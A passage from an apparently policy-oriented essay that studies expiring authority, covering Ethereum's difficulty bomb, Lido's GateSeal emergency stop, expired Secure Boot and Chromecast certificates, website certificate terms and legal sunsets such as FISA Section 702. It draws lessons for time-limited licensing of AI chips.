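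Ethereum's developers wanted to replace mining with proof of stake, in which people deposit ether for the right to add blocks. This would use far less electricity, but miners would lose their income, so they had a motive to keep the old system going. In August 2015, days after Ethereum's launch, *Ethereum Protocol Update 1* (Tual, 2015) announced an extra term in the difficulty formula that "guarantees a hard-fork point in the next 16 months". (A hard fork is a change of rules that older software can't follow.) The term soon became known as the difficulty bomb. Marti Haynes, Klopfenstein and Nag say the bomb was also meant to keep the developers working on the switch.

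Developers write up suggested rule changes as numbered Ethereum Improvement Proposals, or EIPs. Under the rules from March 2016, each block's difficulty had three parts:

new difficulty = previous difficulty + adjustment + 2ᵏ, where k = (block number ÷ 100,000, rounded down) − 2

The adjustment worked in steps of 1/2,048 of the previous difficulty. It added one step if a block took under 10 seconds and made no change if it took 10 to 19. It removed one step at 20 seconds and another for each further 10 seconds, up to 99 steps. The bomb is the 2ᵏ term, which doubled every 100,000 blocks, or about every 15 days.

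Ethereum's difficulty was about 71 trillion in September 2016, according to *ECIP 1010* (Artamonov, 2016), so one step was about 35 billion. At block 2,000,000, k is 18 and the bomb adds 262,144, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of a step. At block 5,000,000, k is 48 and the bomb adds 281 trillion, about four times the September 2016 difficulty. The adjustment can remove at most 5% per block, so it can't offset this increase. With the same mining power, the puzzle would become roughly a hundred times harder, and a block would take nearly half an hour.

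Users would notice the bomb long before that. In a forum thread on *EIP-3554*, a developer found from past records that blocks began to slow visibly when the bomb reached about a tenth of a step. This first happened on 1 May 2017, at block 3,630,000, when the bomb added 17 billion to a difficulty of 336 trillion. Four more doublings, or about two months, would have taken it past a full step, and each full step adds roughly ten seconds to the average block time. Extra mining power delayed the slowdown somewhat, because whenever the difficulty doubled, the bomb needed another 100,000 blocks to catch up.

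### Six postponements

Developers postponed the bomb by giving its unchanged formula a false block number. *EIP-2384* (Conner, 2019), for example, changed the amount the software subtracted from the real block number from 5 million to 9 million. When the change took effect at block 9,200,000, the formula used block 200,000, and the bomb added 1 to the difficulty instead of 1.1 trillion. The amount added then started doubling again.

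The Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol History* gives the dates of the upgrades that moved the bomb:

1. Byzantium, 16 October 2017. *EIP-649* gave the bomb another 3 million blocks because proof of stake was behind schedule. Average block times had reached 30 seconds.
2. Constantinople, 28 February 2019. EIP-1234 added 2 million blocks because, as the Ethereum Foundation (2019) explained, the bomb was slowing the network again. That month miners were producing fewer than 4,500 blocks a day, or one every 19 seconds at best, according to cryptonewz's *Ethereum's Blockchain Is Once Again Feeling the 'Difficulty Bomb' Effect* (2019). The daily count rose by more than 1,500 within 24 hours of the upgrade.
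3. Muir Glacier, 2 January 2020. EIP-2384 added 4 million blocks to last until a key part of the new system was ready. Block times had risen from 13.1 to 14.3 seconds, and Conner forecast 20 seconds by the end of December and over 30 from February.
4. London, 5 August 2021. *EIP-3554* added 700,000 blocks because developers were aiming to make the switch, or another planned upgrade, before December.
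5. Arrow Glacier, 9 December 2021. Beiko, Hancock and Rush (2021), in *EIP-4345*, added 1 million blocks and aimed for a switch before June 2022. If it wasn't ready by then, they wrote, "the bomb can be delayed further".
6. Gray Glacier, 30 June 2022. *EIP-5133* added 700,000 blocks so that the bomb wouldn't degrade the network too early. Blocks were taking about 14.5 seconds.

By the tenth-of-a-step rule, the bomb was still too small to notice when the two 2021 upgrades took effect.

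The Muir Glacier delay surprised developers, who had not expected the bomb to take effect before a later upgrade. They had to arrange a second hard fork less than four weeks after the one they had planned. *EIP-2387* attributed the problem to the bomb's design. The bomb interacted with the adjustment that kept block times steady, so predicting its effect meant guessing months ahead how much mining power the network would have.

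On a call in April 2022, before the last delay, the developers decided not to move the bomb. Buterin argued that they could live with 21- or 25-second blocks for a while, as they had before. According to *Something called a 'difficulty bomb' could freeze the entire Ethereum network* (Locke, 2022), one reason was that preparing a delay would take time away from the switch. Christine Kim, a researcher at the investment firm Galaxy Digital, suspected that the developers were also worried about how another delay would look. In June, after finding bugs in a test of the switch, they agreed to delay the bomb. "It looks bad to the community, but there's nothing you can do about that," one participant told BNN Bloomberg.

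Ethereum switched to proof of stake on 15 September 2022, at block 15,537,394. EIP-5133 had predicted that the bomb would become noticeable about 7,000 blocks, or roughly a day, earlier, but the switch came before any serious slowdown. *EIP-3675* (Kalinin, Ryan and Buterin, 2021) set the difficulty to zero and stopped using the formula. Because mining had ended, developers did not have to disable the bomb separately.

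### Who could move the deadline

A small group of developers discussed each delay on public calls and agreed to it by rough consensus, without a formal vote. Several independent teams then added the delay to their versions of the Ethereum software. But a change to a blockchain of this kind takes effect only if node operators, the people who run its computers, choose to install it (Federal Reserve, 2024).

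*Gray Glacier Upgrade Announcement* (Beiko, 2022) gave operators 11 days to update. Anyone who didn't would be stuck on a separate chain with the old rules and the old deadline. On the day of the Muir Glacier upgrade, 92% of nodes were already following the new rules, according to cryptonewz (2020).

Operators could also install software that no Ethereum developer had approved. Ethereum Classic, a rival blockchain that split off in 2016, first paused the bomb and then planned to remove it at block 5,900,000. Artamonov (2018) argued in *ECIP 1041* that Classic had no plans to move to proof of stake soon, so the bomb would only destroy the network. In August 2022, a group of miners who wanted to keep mining after Ethereum's switch to proof of stake announced that they had dismantled the bomb in their own version too, as Locke (2022) reported in *Ethereum miners behind proposed fork say they’ve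 dismantled the ‘difficulty bomb’*.

Anyone with programming skills could therefore remove the bomb easily. The hard part was persuading other people to use the modified software, since a blockchain is of little use if nobody else is on it.

### Did the bomb work?

The bomb did not work as a deadline. Tual's 16 months became more than seven years. By 2019 Afri Schoedon, who managed releases for one of the main versions of the software, was calling the bomb "an annoyance that no longer serves a purpose" and had proposed delaying it indefinitely. The bomb had been meant to set the developers' schedule, but for the last three delays they estimated when they would be ready to switch and set the bomb to match. In June 2022, for example, they raised a proposed delay from 500,000 blocks to 700,000 because mid-September felt right to the teams involved.

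The bomb's defenders instead valued it for forcing the community to make a decision. Micah Zoltu, another developer, told CoinDesk for *Ethereum Devs Reconsider ‘Difficulty Bomb’ Timing as Hard Forks Loom* (2019) that the best argument for an expiry was to ensure "that there is no option for 'do nothing'". EIP-2387 lists similar aims among the bomb's original purposes, which included making the community repeatedly come back into agreement and stopping the developers from freezing the software without the community's approval. The bomb did work in this respect, because six times the developers had to make a public case for a delay and the operators had to install it.

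The operators may have had little real choice about accepting the delay. SmeargleUsedFly (2018), in *EIP-1227*, pointed out that anyone who rejected Byzantium had to stay on a chain whose blocks already took more than 30 seconds and would only get slower. Byzantium also cut the miners' reward from 5 ether to 3, and operators had no practical way to get the delay without the cut. The developers argued that the bomb would have reduced miners' income anyway, so a delay without a cut would have given miners a windfall.

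Zoltu made a related objection in *EIP-1240*, a 2018 proposal to remove the bomb, which he later withdrew. If the developers doubted that people would want proof of stake, he wrote, they should reconsider their priorities instead of forcing it on users. He expected almost everyone to switch without extra pressure.

Three of the six upgrades (Byzantium, Constantinople and London) combined the delay with other changes, and the other three contained only the delay. An upgrade containing only the delay is much better for getting a real decision about the deadline. Even then, the outcome was never really in doubt, because the alternative was a frozen network, which almost nobody wanted. The bomb could force a decision, but it gave people little reason to change their previous one, a problem that also affects the routine renewal of legislation.

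Hancock (2020) argued in *EIP-2515* that the bomb also hurt the wrong people. Slower blocks cost miners and users money, but neither group could fix the problem on its own. The software teams could, but the slowdown affected them less. He proposed a replacement that would start at a predictable block and put more pressure on those teams, but Ethereum never adopted it.

### What carries over to AI chips

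The difficulty bomb supports the suspicion that people will postpone a deadline that would destroy something valuable. Ethereum's users accepted six extensions, and if AI chips stop working when a licensing authority expires, their owners will ask for one too. Hancock's complaint would also apply, because the owners would lose their chips while the signers decided what to do. If the restriction lapses instead and the chips keep running, the signers are the ones who have to act and the ones who lose power if they miss the deadline.

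Ethereum operators could run any version of the software, including one without a bomb, so the developers had to persuade them to accept a new deadline. A locked chip accepts only firmware that its key holder has signed. Chip owners therefore couldn't move a deadline without the key, even if they all agreed to. The key holder could postpone it without their consent for as long as their chips still needed licences, unless the end date were in circuits that no update could change.

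An extension for chips could also be secret, like those Aarne and Petrie fear from their approvers. Ethereum's developers had to publish every delay because the nodes had to agree on the rules, but chips don't need to agree with each other. To make extensions public, a designer could borrow Buterin's idea for the weekly notices and have each chip require proof that the extension had appeared on a blockchain.

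But the same independence would help owners once an end date had passed. An Ethereum operator who refused an upgrade was left on a nearly empty network. An unlocked AI chip would keep doing useful work whatever others installed, so its owner could refuse a new restriction alone.

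## Lido's GateSeal: an emergency stop that works once and lapses

Lido, a service built on Ethereum, borrowed the idea of the difficulty bomb to limit an emergency power. Lido pools its users' ether, deposits it for the right to add blocks, and gives each user a token called stETH that represents their share. It runs on smart contracts, programs that every Ethereum node executes in the same way. Holders of a separate token, LDO, vote on changes to those contracts.

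In 2023 Lido was preparing to let users withdraw their ether. If a flaw in the new contracts had let a thief take users' money, LDO holders would have needed about three days to vote on a response. Lido therefore gave a six-member committee a way to stop withdrawals at once. A committee that can freeze withdrawals whenever it likes can also hold users' savings hostage, and *GateSeal*, Lido's documentation for the mechanism, calls such unrestricted power "utterly reckless". So Lido limited the committee's power with the GateSeal, a small contract that lets the committee pause certain other contracts once, for a limited time, before a set date.

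### How a seal works

Etherscan, a site for reading Ethereum's records, displays the code, which works as follows:

1. Lido creates a seal with a committee, a list of contracts it can pause, a length for the pause and an end date. The code accepts a pause of 4 to 14 days and an end date up to 365 days away.
2. LDO holders vote to give the seal permission to pause those contracts.
3. In an emergency, the committee sends an order that names some or all of the contracts.
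4. The seal checks that the order came from the committee and that the current block's timestamp is earlier than the end date.
5. The seal changes its own end date to the present moment, which uses it up, and then pauses the contracts. (If any of them fails to pause, Ethereum cancels the whole order, including the change of date, so the committee can try again.)
6. The contracts start working again by themselves when the pause ends. LDO holders can vote to end it sooner.

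The code has no function for moving the end date later, and nobody can update a seal after creating it.

A comment in the code compares the end date to Ethereum's difficulty bomb, because it was meant to push Lido to get rid of seals altogether. The end date has a much milder effect than Ethereum's bomb, since withdrawals carry on as normal when a seal expires and users lose only the protection it gave.

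According to *Lido V2 GateSeal Committee*, the first committee had three Lido contributors and three outsiders, and any three of the six could order a pause, so the contributors could have acted without the outsiders. A separate shared wallet enforces the three-signature rule. The seal itself accepts orders from a single address and doesn't check that a group controls that address, though in another note the developers "pinky-promise" that a group always will.

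The first seal covered two contracts, one for users' withdrawals and one for the requests that tell operators to release staked ether. It allowed a six-day pause and expired on 1 May 2024.

Nobody had used a seal in the three years to April 2026. The closest the committee came was a 2024 drill on a test network, when it responded to a simulated flaw in just under 25 minutes. The drill showed that the signers could act quickly, but no committee has yet had to give up the power after using it.

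### Renewal by near-unanimous vote

To replace a seal, Lido creates a new one, pays outside auditors to check it, and asks LDO holders to vote twice, first in an online poll on a site called Snapshot and then in a binding vote on the blockchain. According to Lido's *Moving To Two-Phase Voting*, the binding vote passes only if more than half of the tokens voted are in favour and the tokens in favour amount to more than 50 million LDO, which is 5% of the total.

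The forum thread *Renew GateSeal for the Withdrawal Queue and Validator Exit Bus Oracle* records the first renewal, in April 2024. The proposal argued that a mistaken pause would do limited harm, so a fast way to pause was worth keeping, and it asked the committee to replace at least one signer and hold the drill. Comments were favourable, including one from a committee member. The binding vote took effect only days before the old seal expired.

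The recorded votes on the seals and their successor show almost no opposition:

| Vote | What LDO holders approved | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024, poll | A new seal, to April 2025 | 56.1 million | 90 |
| December 2024, poll | A longer pause, along with longer votes | 57.68 million | 113 |
| 2025, binding | New seals, to March 2026 | 50.11 million | 36 |
| July 2025, poll | Separate seals for different contracts, in a wider upgrade | 52.32 million | 12 |
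| May 2026, poll | A permanent replacement for seals | 54.32 million | 0 |

Low turnout was a greater threat to renewal than opposition. In the 2025 binding vote, 294 participants voted 50,107,878 tokens in favour, only about 108,000 more than the minimum. If one large holder had forgotten to vote, Lido would have had to hold the vote again. Narrow margins were fairly normal for Lido. The Block's *Lido DAO votes to enable dual governance, giving stakers veto power* (2025) noted that its votes often pass the minimum by only a few million tokens despite near-unanimous support. Some holders probably don't bother to vote once a proposal has enough tokens to pass.

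In July 2025, Lido split the seal in two because a committee that paused only one of the two withdrawal contracts would have used up the single seal and left the other contract unprotected. The new seals ran until September 2026, six months longer than the one they replaced, and were part of the same binding vote as a large upgrade. An LDO holder who objected to the extra six months would have had to vote against the upgrade as well.

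LDO holders thus replaced the original withdrawals seal three times, and they don't appear to have ever refused to renew one.

### A longer pause and a second power

Lido bases the length of the pause on how long LDO holders need to respond. In December 2024 they extended their votes from three days to five to give people more time to take part. *GateSeal Renewal for 2025-2026* explains that the new pause would last twice the voting time plus one day, which increased it from six days to 11.

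In 2025 Lido introduced Dual Governance, which lets stETH holders who object to a decision by LDO holders delay it so they have time to withdraw their ether. This adds at least four days to any response. The mechanism that replaced the seals in 2026 has a 21-day pause, to cover two five-day votes, the four-day delay and a week for preparation.

The emergency power more than tripled in length because the body supervising it had become slower. The same could happen with AI chips. If a treaty organisation needed six months to reach a decision, one could reasonably argue for letting an emergency committee stop chips for a year.

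Dual Governance also created a way for a pause to outlast the cap. If stETH holders were contesting a decision, a pause might run out before LDO holders could act, so a new committee can extend a seal's pause until LDO holders end it. It can do this only while governance is outside its normal state. The new committee has the same six members as the old one, and five of them must agree. In a dispute, three of the six could pause withdrawals for 11 days, and five could then make the pause indefinite. Lido's documentation still says that the most a compromised committee could do is pause withdrawals for 14 days, which is true only if no such dispute is under way.

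### The end date that Lido voted away

In April 2026 *CircuitBreaker*, a proposal by forum member azat_s, recommended replacing the seals with a permanent contract. Each seal needed its own audit and votes, and the number of contracts to protect had grown from two to 11. The proposal described the trouble of renewal as an "inconvenience bomb" meant to push Lido towards a permanent solution.

The permanent solution people had in mind in 2024 was to do without a committee. In the first renewal debate, one participant suggested letting anyone pause the contracts by proving that the contracts had broken one of their own basic rules. Eventually, Lido would check the code so thoroughly that it could remove the emergency stop. Both would take years of work. Lido still had no alternative to the committee, so it kept the committee and removed the inconvenience of renewing the emergency stop every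 year.

CircuitBreaker keeps some of GateSeal's limits. According to Lido's *CircuitBreaker* documentation, a committee can pause each contract only once before LDO holders have to reappoint the committee for that contract, and it can't choose how long the pause lasts. LDO holders can change the length, but not to more than 60 days.

But the committee can now extend its own authority by sending a "heartbeat", a routine message showing that its members can still act together. Each heartbeat gives it another year. If a year passes without one, the committee loses its power and can't restore it without a vote. LDO holders could lengthen the interval to as much as three years.

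Under the old system, the committee lost its power if LDO holders did nothing. Now it keeps the power unless LDO holders vote to remove it or its own members stop responding. The heartbeat shows whether the committee still works, which a seal couldn't do, but it sets no fixed end date for the committee's power.

Cp0x, who votes on behalf of other LDO holders, supported the switch in *Cp0x Delegate Thread* as "a technical change to the contracts without changing their functionality". Nobody voted against it, whereas DefiLlama shows two other proposals that closed the same day winning with about 91% and 95% of the vote. A binding vote in June then covered the transfer of all 11 contracts, and the next binding vote assigned CircuitBreaker committees to new contracts. The last of the old seals was due to expire on 3 December 2026.

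The supporters had a reasonable case. The committee can't take anyone's money or change the code, and a late renewal would leave users unprotected. They also pointed out that AI tools were making flaws easier to find. When somebody asked how long a decentralised service could justify a centralised emergency stop, one supporter replied, "as long as the protocol can fail faster than governance can respond". That may be right, but the same reasoning would justify keeping almost any emergency power forever.

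Another of Lido's temporary powers was due to end on 20 June 2026. It lets two seven-member committees, acting together, switch off Dual Governance if someone finds a serious flaw in it. *Extend Dual Governance Emergency Protection for one additional year* proposed moving the end date to June 2027, again citing the flaws that AI tools were finding. LDO holders can change that date directly, so the extension needed no new contract.

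Most of Lido's emergency powers never had an expiry date. Lido's *Emergency Brakes* lists ten other committees, which can stop transfers of users' tokens to and from other blockchains, and gives no expiry date for any of them.

### Whom the seal bound

Three dishonest members of the six-member committee could have used the seal to stop withdrawals only once, for 11 days in normal circumstances. Even all six together couldn't have postponed the seal's expiry date.

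LDO holders faced no such limit. They could issue a new seal the day after the committee used the old one, so a series of 11-day pauses could have continued for as long as they kept voting for it. Lido's *Protocol levers* also lists both of the original withdrawal contracts as upgradeable by vote, and an upgrade could have added a pause with no end date.

Separating the committee from the voters who renew its power is still worthwhile, because a committee that misused a seal would have had to ask them for another. But the separation was incomplete, since half of the first committee worked on Lido and members could argue for renewal on the forum. A pause would also trap the money of stETH holders, who weren't the voters and got a formal way to object only in 2025.

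### A single-use stop for AI chips

An emergency stop like this for AI chips would reverse the default in Petrie's and Buterin's designs. Chips would run without needing permission, and a committee could issue one order to halt them for up to 14 days. Each chip would blow a fuse when the order halted it, and the committee could not halt it again until a different body had signed a new authorisation.

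A designer could also limit the renewing body by giving each chip only five such fuses. After five stops, or at most 70 days of lost work, no signature could halt the chip again. Lido's contracts had no such limit. On a chip, the limit would have to be built into circuits that no update could change.

The scheme depends on the order reaching the chip. Lido's committee doesn't have this problem, because the seal and the contracts it pauses are on the same blockchain and nobody can keep an order from them. The owner of a closed data centre could withhold the order. To prevent this, each chip would have to require regular proof that nobody had issued a stop, and shut down if the proof didn't arrive. The chips would then depend on outside messages again, though owners could at least copy the proof from any public source.

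A seal also gets the time from Ethereum, whose nodes all agree on the date of each block. A chip has no clock that its owner can't interfere with, which is also a problem for Buterin's weekly notices.

Ethereum's public record would be just as hard to reproduce for AI chips. Anyone can look up which contracts have permission to pause Lido's withdrawals, so LDO holders couldn't have issued a secret seal. Anyone can also read a seal's end date from the contract itself, which is useful because Lido's own list of committees gave 1 March 2026 for seals that actually ran until 12 September. Outsiders can't see which authorisations the chips in a closed data centre have accepted, and the chips can't detect whether someone has secretly signed another.

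## Expired certificates in devices: Secure Boot in 2026 and Chromecast in 2025

Lido's seals expire on time because every Ethereum node agrees on the date. The certificates in ordinary devices also have end dates, but many devices never check those dates. A certificate is a statement, signed by an issuer, that a public key belongs to a particular company or device and may be used for a particular purpose.

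Certificates usually form a chain. A manufacturer signs an intermediate certificate with a root key that it seldom uses. It then uses the intermediate key to sign certificates for individual devices or pieces of software. Anyone who has the root's public key can check every signature in the chain.

Readers commenting on *Linux and Secure Boot certificate expiration* (Edge, 2025) gave several reasons for putting an end date on a certificate. If somebody steals a private key and nobody notices, the date limits how long the thief can use it. The date also retires old cryptography, since certificates with keys short enough to break would otherwise still be valid. The standard certificate format also requires a date, even if nobody intends to enforce it. One reader doubted that a ten-year term gave much protection against theft, because the thief could have years left.

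The date has no effect unless a device compares it with a clock and rejects the certificate when the date has passed.

### Secure Boot and a date that firmware ignores

Each time a Windows PC starts, its firmware runs a check called Secure Boot. The firmware verifies the signature on the software that will load Windows, because Windows has trouble detecting malware that started before it did. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) describes a hierarchy of keys and lists:

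1. The platform key usually belongs to the PC's manufacturer and authorises changes to the next level.
2. The key enrollment keys belong to Microsoft and sometimes to the manufacturer too. Their holders can change the two lists below.
3. The allowed list contains certificates for software that may run at startup.
4. The disallowed list contains software and certificates that the firmware must reject.

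Every Windows PC with Secure Boot originally carried the same Microsoft certificates, which dated from 2011. They expired in 2026:

| Expiry date | What the certificate's key signed |
|---|---|
| 24 June | Changes to the allowed and disallowed lists |
| 27 June | Other companies' startup software, and the drivers stored on graphics and network cards |
| 19 October | The software that loads Windows |

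Garrett, in *Secure boot certificate rollover is real but probably won't hurt you*, explained in July 2025 why PCs would keep starting. A PC's clock has to be set from outside, and its firmware can't check whether the time is correct. If the clock were wrong and the firmware rejected the graphics card's driver as a result, the screen would stay blank and the owner couldn't see to correct the clock. The reference code for this kind of firmware therefore turns off the date check. Garrett found that the current startup software for Fedora, a version of Linux, still worked even though it relied on an intermediate certificate that had expired in 2024.

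One of Edge's readers added that the check would do little for security, because an intruder who controlled a PC could set its clock. The reader also thought enforcing the dates would be "a total disaster", because graphics and network cards would all fail on 27 June.

Edge had been less sure that every manufacturer's firmware would ignore the expiry dates. But by 24 October 2026, after the last of those dates had passed, Maldonado (2026) reported in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* that PCs without the new certificates were still starting.

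The dates did restrict Microsoft, which stops signing new software with a key once its certificate has expired. A PC with only the old certificates keeps getting ordinary Windows updates, but it can't get new versions of the software that loads Windows, additions to the disallowed list, or fixes for newly found flaws in the startup process. Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) calls this "a degraded security state" and warns that newer operating systems and hardware may eventually fail to load on such PCs.

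This looks a little like authority expiry, but it depends on Microsoft choosing not to use its old keys. Without them, Microsoft can no longer change the startup rules on those PCs, which keep running under the last rules they received. The firmware would still accept a new signature made with an old key, whether by Microsoft or by a thief. Ending an old key's power requires adding its certificate to the disallowed list, which takes a new signed order.

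Microsoft also used its 2011 key to sign the update that adds the new certificates to the allowed list. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* (2025) confirms that a PC can install the new certificates even after its old ones have expired. One of Edge's readers thought this made an expiry date set at least 12 years ahead even more pointless.

### The renewal caused more trouble than the expiry

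Microsoft included the new certificates in Windows updates from May 2025, but most PCs didn't apply them straight away. Microsoft rolled them out in stages, starting with models on which it had evidence the change would work. Almost all PCs shipped in 2025 already had them. Microsoft didn't give the new certificates to PCs running unsupported versions of Windows, which included Windows 10 unless the owner had signed up for extended updates.

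Some PCs also needed new firmware from their manufacturer. As Microsoft (2026) explained that June, only the manufacturer can authorise changes at the root of Secure Boot. Microsoft could add certificates to the allowed list with its own key, but replacing that key required a signature from the manufacturer's platform key. Edge reported that at least one manufacturer had lost access to the private half of its platform key. Nobody could authorise the replacement on that company's PCs in the normal way, and the alternative, changing the platform key itself, was untried.

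Richard Hughes, who maintains a service that delivers firmware updates to Linux users, told Edge's sources in 2025 that about 98% of key replacements and 99% of allowed-list updates were succeeding. At those rates, if a million PCs attempted both updates, about 20,000 key replacements and 10,000 allowed-list updates would fail.

Many of the failures were hard to fix. *Microsoft and OEMs couldn't fix all Secure Boot errors* (Windows Latest, 2026) reports that an administrator with more than 7,000 HP laptops found in testing that forcing the new certificates onto them caused BitLocker, Windows' disk encryption, to require a recovery key. On one model this happened every time until he went back to older firmware. Another user reported that HP had dropped some models from its supported list because their memory had no room for the new certificates. One writer gave up on a desktop PC's firmware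 and replaced the motherboard. In July 2026, Microsoft blocked the update on some devices where it was failing (Collins, 2026, *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked*).

The renewal itself could stop a PC from starting. If Windows had already switched to startup software signed with a new key, and the owner then reset the firmware to factory settings that lacked the new certificate, Secure Boot would block Windows. The owner would need a recovery USB stick to put the certificate back.

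Another set of Microsoft certificates has a firmer deadline. Windows uses them to confirm that it is connecting to genuine update servers, and they expire on 17 May or 19 June 2027, depending on the version of Windows. *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that PCs without replacement certificates will lose access to Windows Update, through which most of them would have received the replacements. Owners of supported versions will be able to download the necessary update manually.

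### Chromecast and a date that Google missed

A Chromecast is a small device that plugs into a television and plays video chosen on a phone. The Chromecast Audio plugs into speakers and plays music. On 9 March 2025, second-generation Chromecasts and Chromecast Audios around the world stopped accepting video and music from many apps. Users saw a message that the device was untrusted.

The cause was an intermediate certificate with a ten-year term. According to Bitdefender's *Chromecast chaos*, nobody at Google seems to have renewed it since the product's launch. A software developer on Google's support forum wrote that each device's own certificate lasted 20 years, and that older and newer models also had 20-year intermediates. The developer guessed that Google had set no reminder because its certificates normally lasted so long. A certificate chain is valid only until the first certificate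 in it expires, so the devices' own 20-year certificates didn't help.

Bitdefender says that Google's servers could no longer confirm that the Chromecasts were genuine. The devices still worked, but the apps rejected them. The workarounds suggest that much of the checking took place on users' phones and computers rather than on Google's servers. Android Authority described a hidden phone setting that restored casting, and a way to make the Chrome browser accept the expired certificate. Other users were able to set up a Chromecast again by setting their phone's clock to a date before 9 March.

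Google acknowledged the problem on 10 March and had found the cause by the next day. It began sending out new firmware on 13 March and declared the disruption fixed on 17 March, eight days after the certificate expired.

People who had tried a factory reset waited longer for the repair. Several users complained that Google's help pages or staff had recommended resetting. A Chromecast had to be online to receive the repair, but the expired certificate stopped the Google Home app from reconnecting a reset device. Google therefore had to update the app too, and Google (2025) said that this update would reach everyone on 20 March. One user set a phone's date back to 1 January and reconnected the Chromecast, which then downloaded the new firmware at once.

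Users could bypass the check on phones and computers they controlled, but they couldn't issue a valid new certificate. Only Google could fix the problem for everyone, including people who didn't know what a certificate was.

### What an end date on a chip would need

Suppose an AI chip accepts licences only from a key whose certificate expires on 31 December 2031. If the chip ignores the date, as Secure Boot does, the key can still sign licences in 2032 and the licensing authority keeps its power. If the chip enforces the date, it rejects new licences from that key. Because it needs a licence to run, it then stops working, as the affected Chromecasts did on 9 March 2025.

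Neither outcome is a sunset. For that, the date would have to apply to the licence check, not to the certificate.

The chip would also need a trustworthy clock. Chromecast owners got past a certificate's expiry date by changing the time on a phone. One of Edge's readers suggested putting a build date in the signed firmware and having the device use the later of that date and its clock. This would stop an owner from setting the device's date earlier than the build date of the installed firmware, but the owner could keep that build date from advancing by declining updates.

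The date check has to be stored where no update can change it, or whoever signs the firmware could remove it. In the reference code for PC firmware, a single option turns off the check on certificate dates. The developers had good reasons to use that option, and an AI chip's engineers would too, for example if a faulty clock made expensive hardware unusable.

An accidental expiry would do far more harm in a data centre than in a home. Chips normally fail a few at a time, but all the chips that share an intermediate certificate would stop together. An operator might then make things worse while troubleshooting, as Chromecast users did by resetting their devices. For example, with Petrie's embedded off-switch, restarting a chip would erase its remaining allowance.

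A manufacturer could reduce this risk by giving batches different expiry dates, so that a forgotten renewal affected only some of them, and by making sure that a stopped chip can still receive a repair. The simplest precaution is a certificate that outlasts the hardware. Google's 20-year certificates would have done this, but a certificate that expires after the chip is discarded doesn't limit anyone's authority over it.

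The manufacturer would probably extend the expiry date, whether or not the law gave it that role. Only PC makers could authorise replacing Microsoft's key enrollment key, and only Google could reissue the Chromecast certificate. This is convenient while the manufacturer is in business and cooperative, but owners may have no way to get a renewal if it has closed, lost its key or stopped supporting the product.

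Hardly anyone would oppose such an extension if the chips had already stopped working. Chromecast users wanted their televisions to work, and some were furious that the renewal took a week. They didn't debate whether Google should control their devices for another term. A licensing authority's new certificate could also arrive as part of an urgent repair, and most owners would install it gratefully.

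### Shorter terms for website certificates

On the web, software does enforce certificate dates, and the people in charge keep shortening the terms. A secure website has a certificate confirming that its key belongs to its web address. Browsers check the certificate's expiry date and warn visitors away if it has passed.

In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate issuers and browser makers agree on rules, voted to reduce the maximum term, then 398 days, in stages. The limit fell to 200 days for certificates issued from 15 March 2026, and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

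One purpose of shorter terms is to limit how long a bad certificate stays usable. An issuer can revoke a certificate early, but browsers don't always learn of the revocation, while they can check an end date without contacting anyone. If an issuer refuses to renew a site's certificate on a randomly chosen day, the site has about 200 days left on average with a 398-day term and about 24 with a 47-day term. With the shorter term, the owner also has to renew about eight times a year instead of once, and is more likely to miss a renewal. The Forum expects owners to automate renewal.

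As with chip licences, shorter terms therefore give the issuer more control. They also help browser makers. If a browser stops accepting new certificates from an issuer, that issuer's old ones expire within 200 days under the current limit, or within 47 days under the 2029 limit. Website owners have some protection because they can usually get a certificate from a competing issuer, sometimes free and within minutes. The owner of a licensed AI chip couldn't switch to another signer unless the manufacturer had set up the chip to accept more than one public key.

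## Sunsets in law: surveillance powers, emergencies and AI chip bills

A statute's end date doesn't need a tamper-proof clock, because officials and courts agree on what day it is. But a legislature can vote to move the date, and once it arrives, the power ends in practice only if officials stop using it and companies stop complying with it.

### The case for a date that legislators can move

The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended the rule in 1787, arguing that it would make legislators regularly debate whether to keep an army and vote on the question in front of their constituents. Supporters of sunset clauses make a similar argument today. Without an end date, a power continues until its opponents get enough votes to repeal it, and many powers never come up for a vote again.

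An end date also changes who has to find the votes. A US law normally needs a majority in the House, 60 of the 100 senators to get past delaying tactics, and the president's signature. Repealing a law takes all of these too, so a minority can protect a power that already exists. Under a sunset clause, the people who want to keep the power have to win all three. Renewal then works much like a 3-of-3 signing scheme, since the House, the Senate or the president can let the power end by withholding consent. (Two-thirds of both houses can override the president.)

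Legislators also know more when they vote again. Just after an attack or an accident, they have to guess how large the danger is and how officials will use their new powers. A temporary law lets them act anyway and reconsider once they have statistics, court rulings and a record of any abuses. They can then keep, amend or end the law. If the danger has grown, they can extend it, but nobody could extend the restrictions on a chip whose circuits unlock on a fixed day.

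Critics reply that renewal becomes routine. Britain passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in November 1974, eight days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham. Its powers were supposed to last six months, but Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting them until the permanent Terrorism Act 2000 replaced them. Legislators risk little by voting to renew, but they could be blamed for the next bomb if they vote against it.

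Some sunsets do take effect. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of many semi-automatic "assault weapons" for ten years, and it let the ban lapse in September 2004. But the ban restricted private citizens. No agency lost a tool it used every day when it ended, and gun makers were waiting to start selling again.

### Section 702 and its six extensions

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is the best current test of a legal sunset. It let US intelligence agencies make phone and internet companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. A special court reviewed the agencies' procedures and approved certifications lasting up to a year. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

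The agencies also collect messages between those targets and Americans. The FBI can search this data for an American's messages without a warrant, and most of the debate over renewal has been about whether it should need one.

Congress passed Section 702 in July 2008 with an end date of 31 December 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) counts four renewals up to 2024, each with a new end date. Congress added two short extensions in 2026:

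| When Congress acted | New end date | Time added |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | 31 December 2017 | 5 years |
| January 2018 | 31 December 2023 | 6 years |
| December 2023 | 19 April 2024 | Under 4 months |
| April 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 2 years |
| 17 April 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 10 days |
| 30 April 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 6 weeks |

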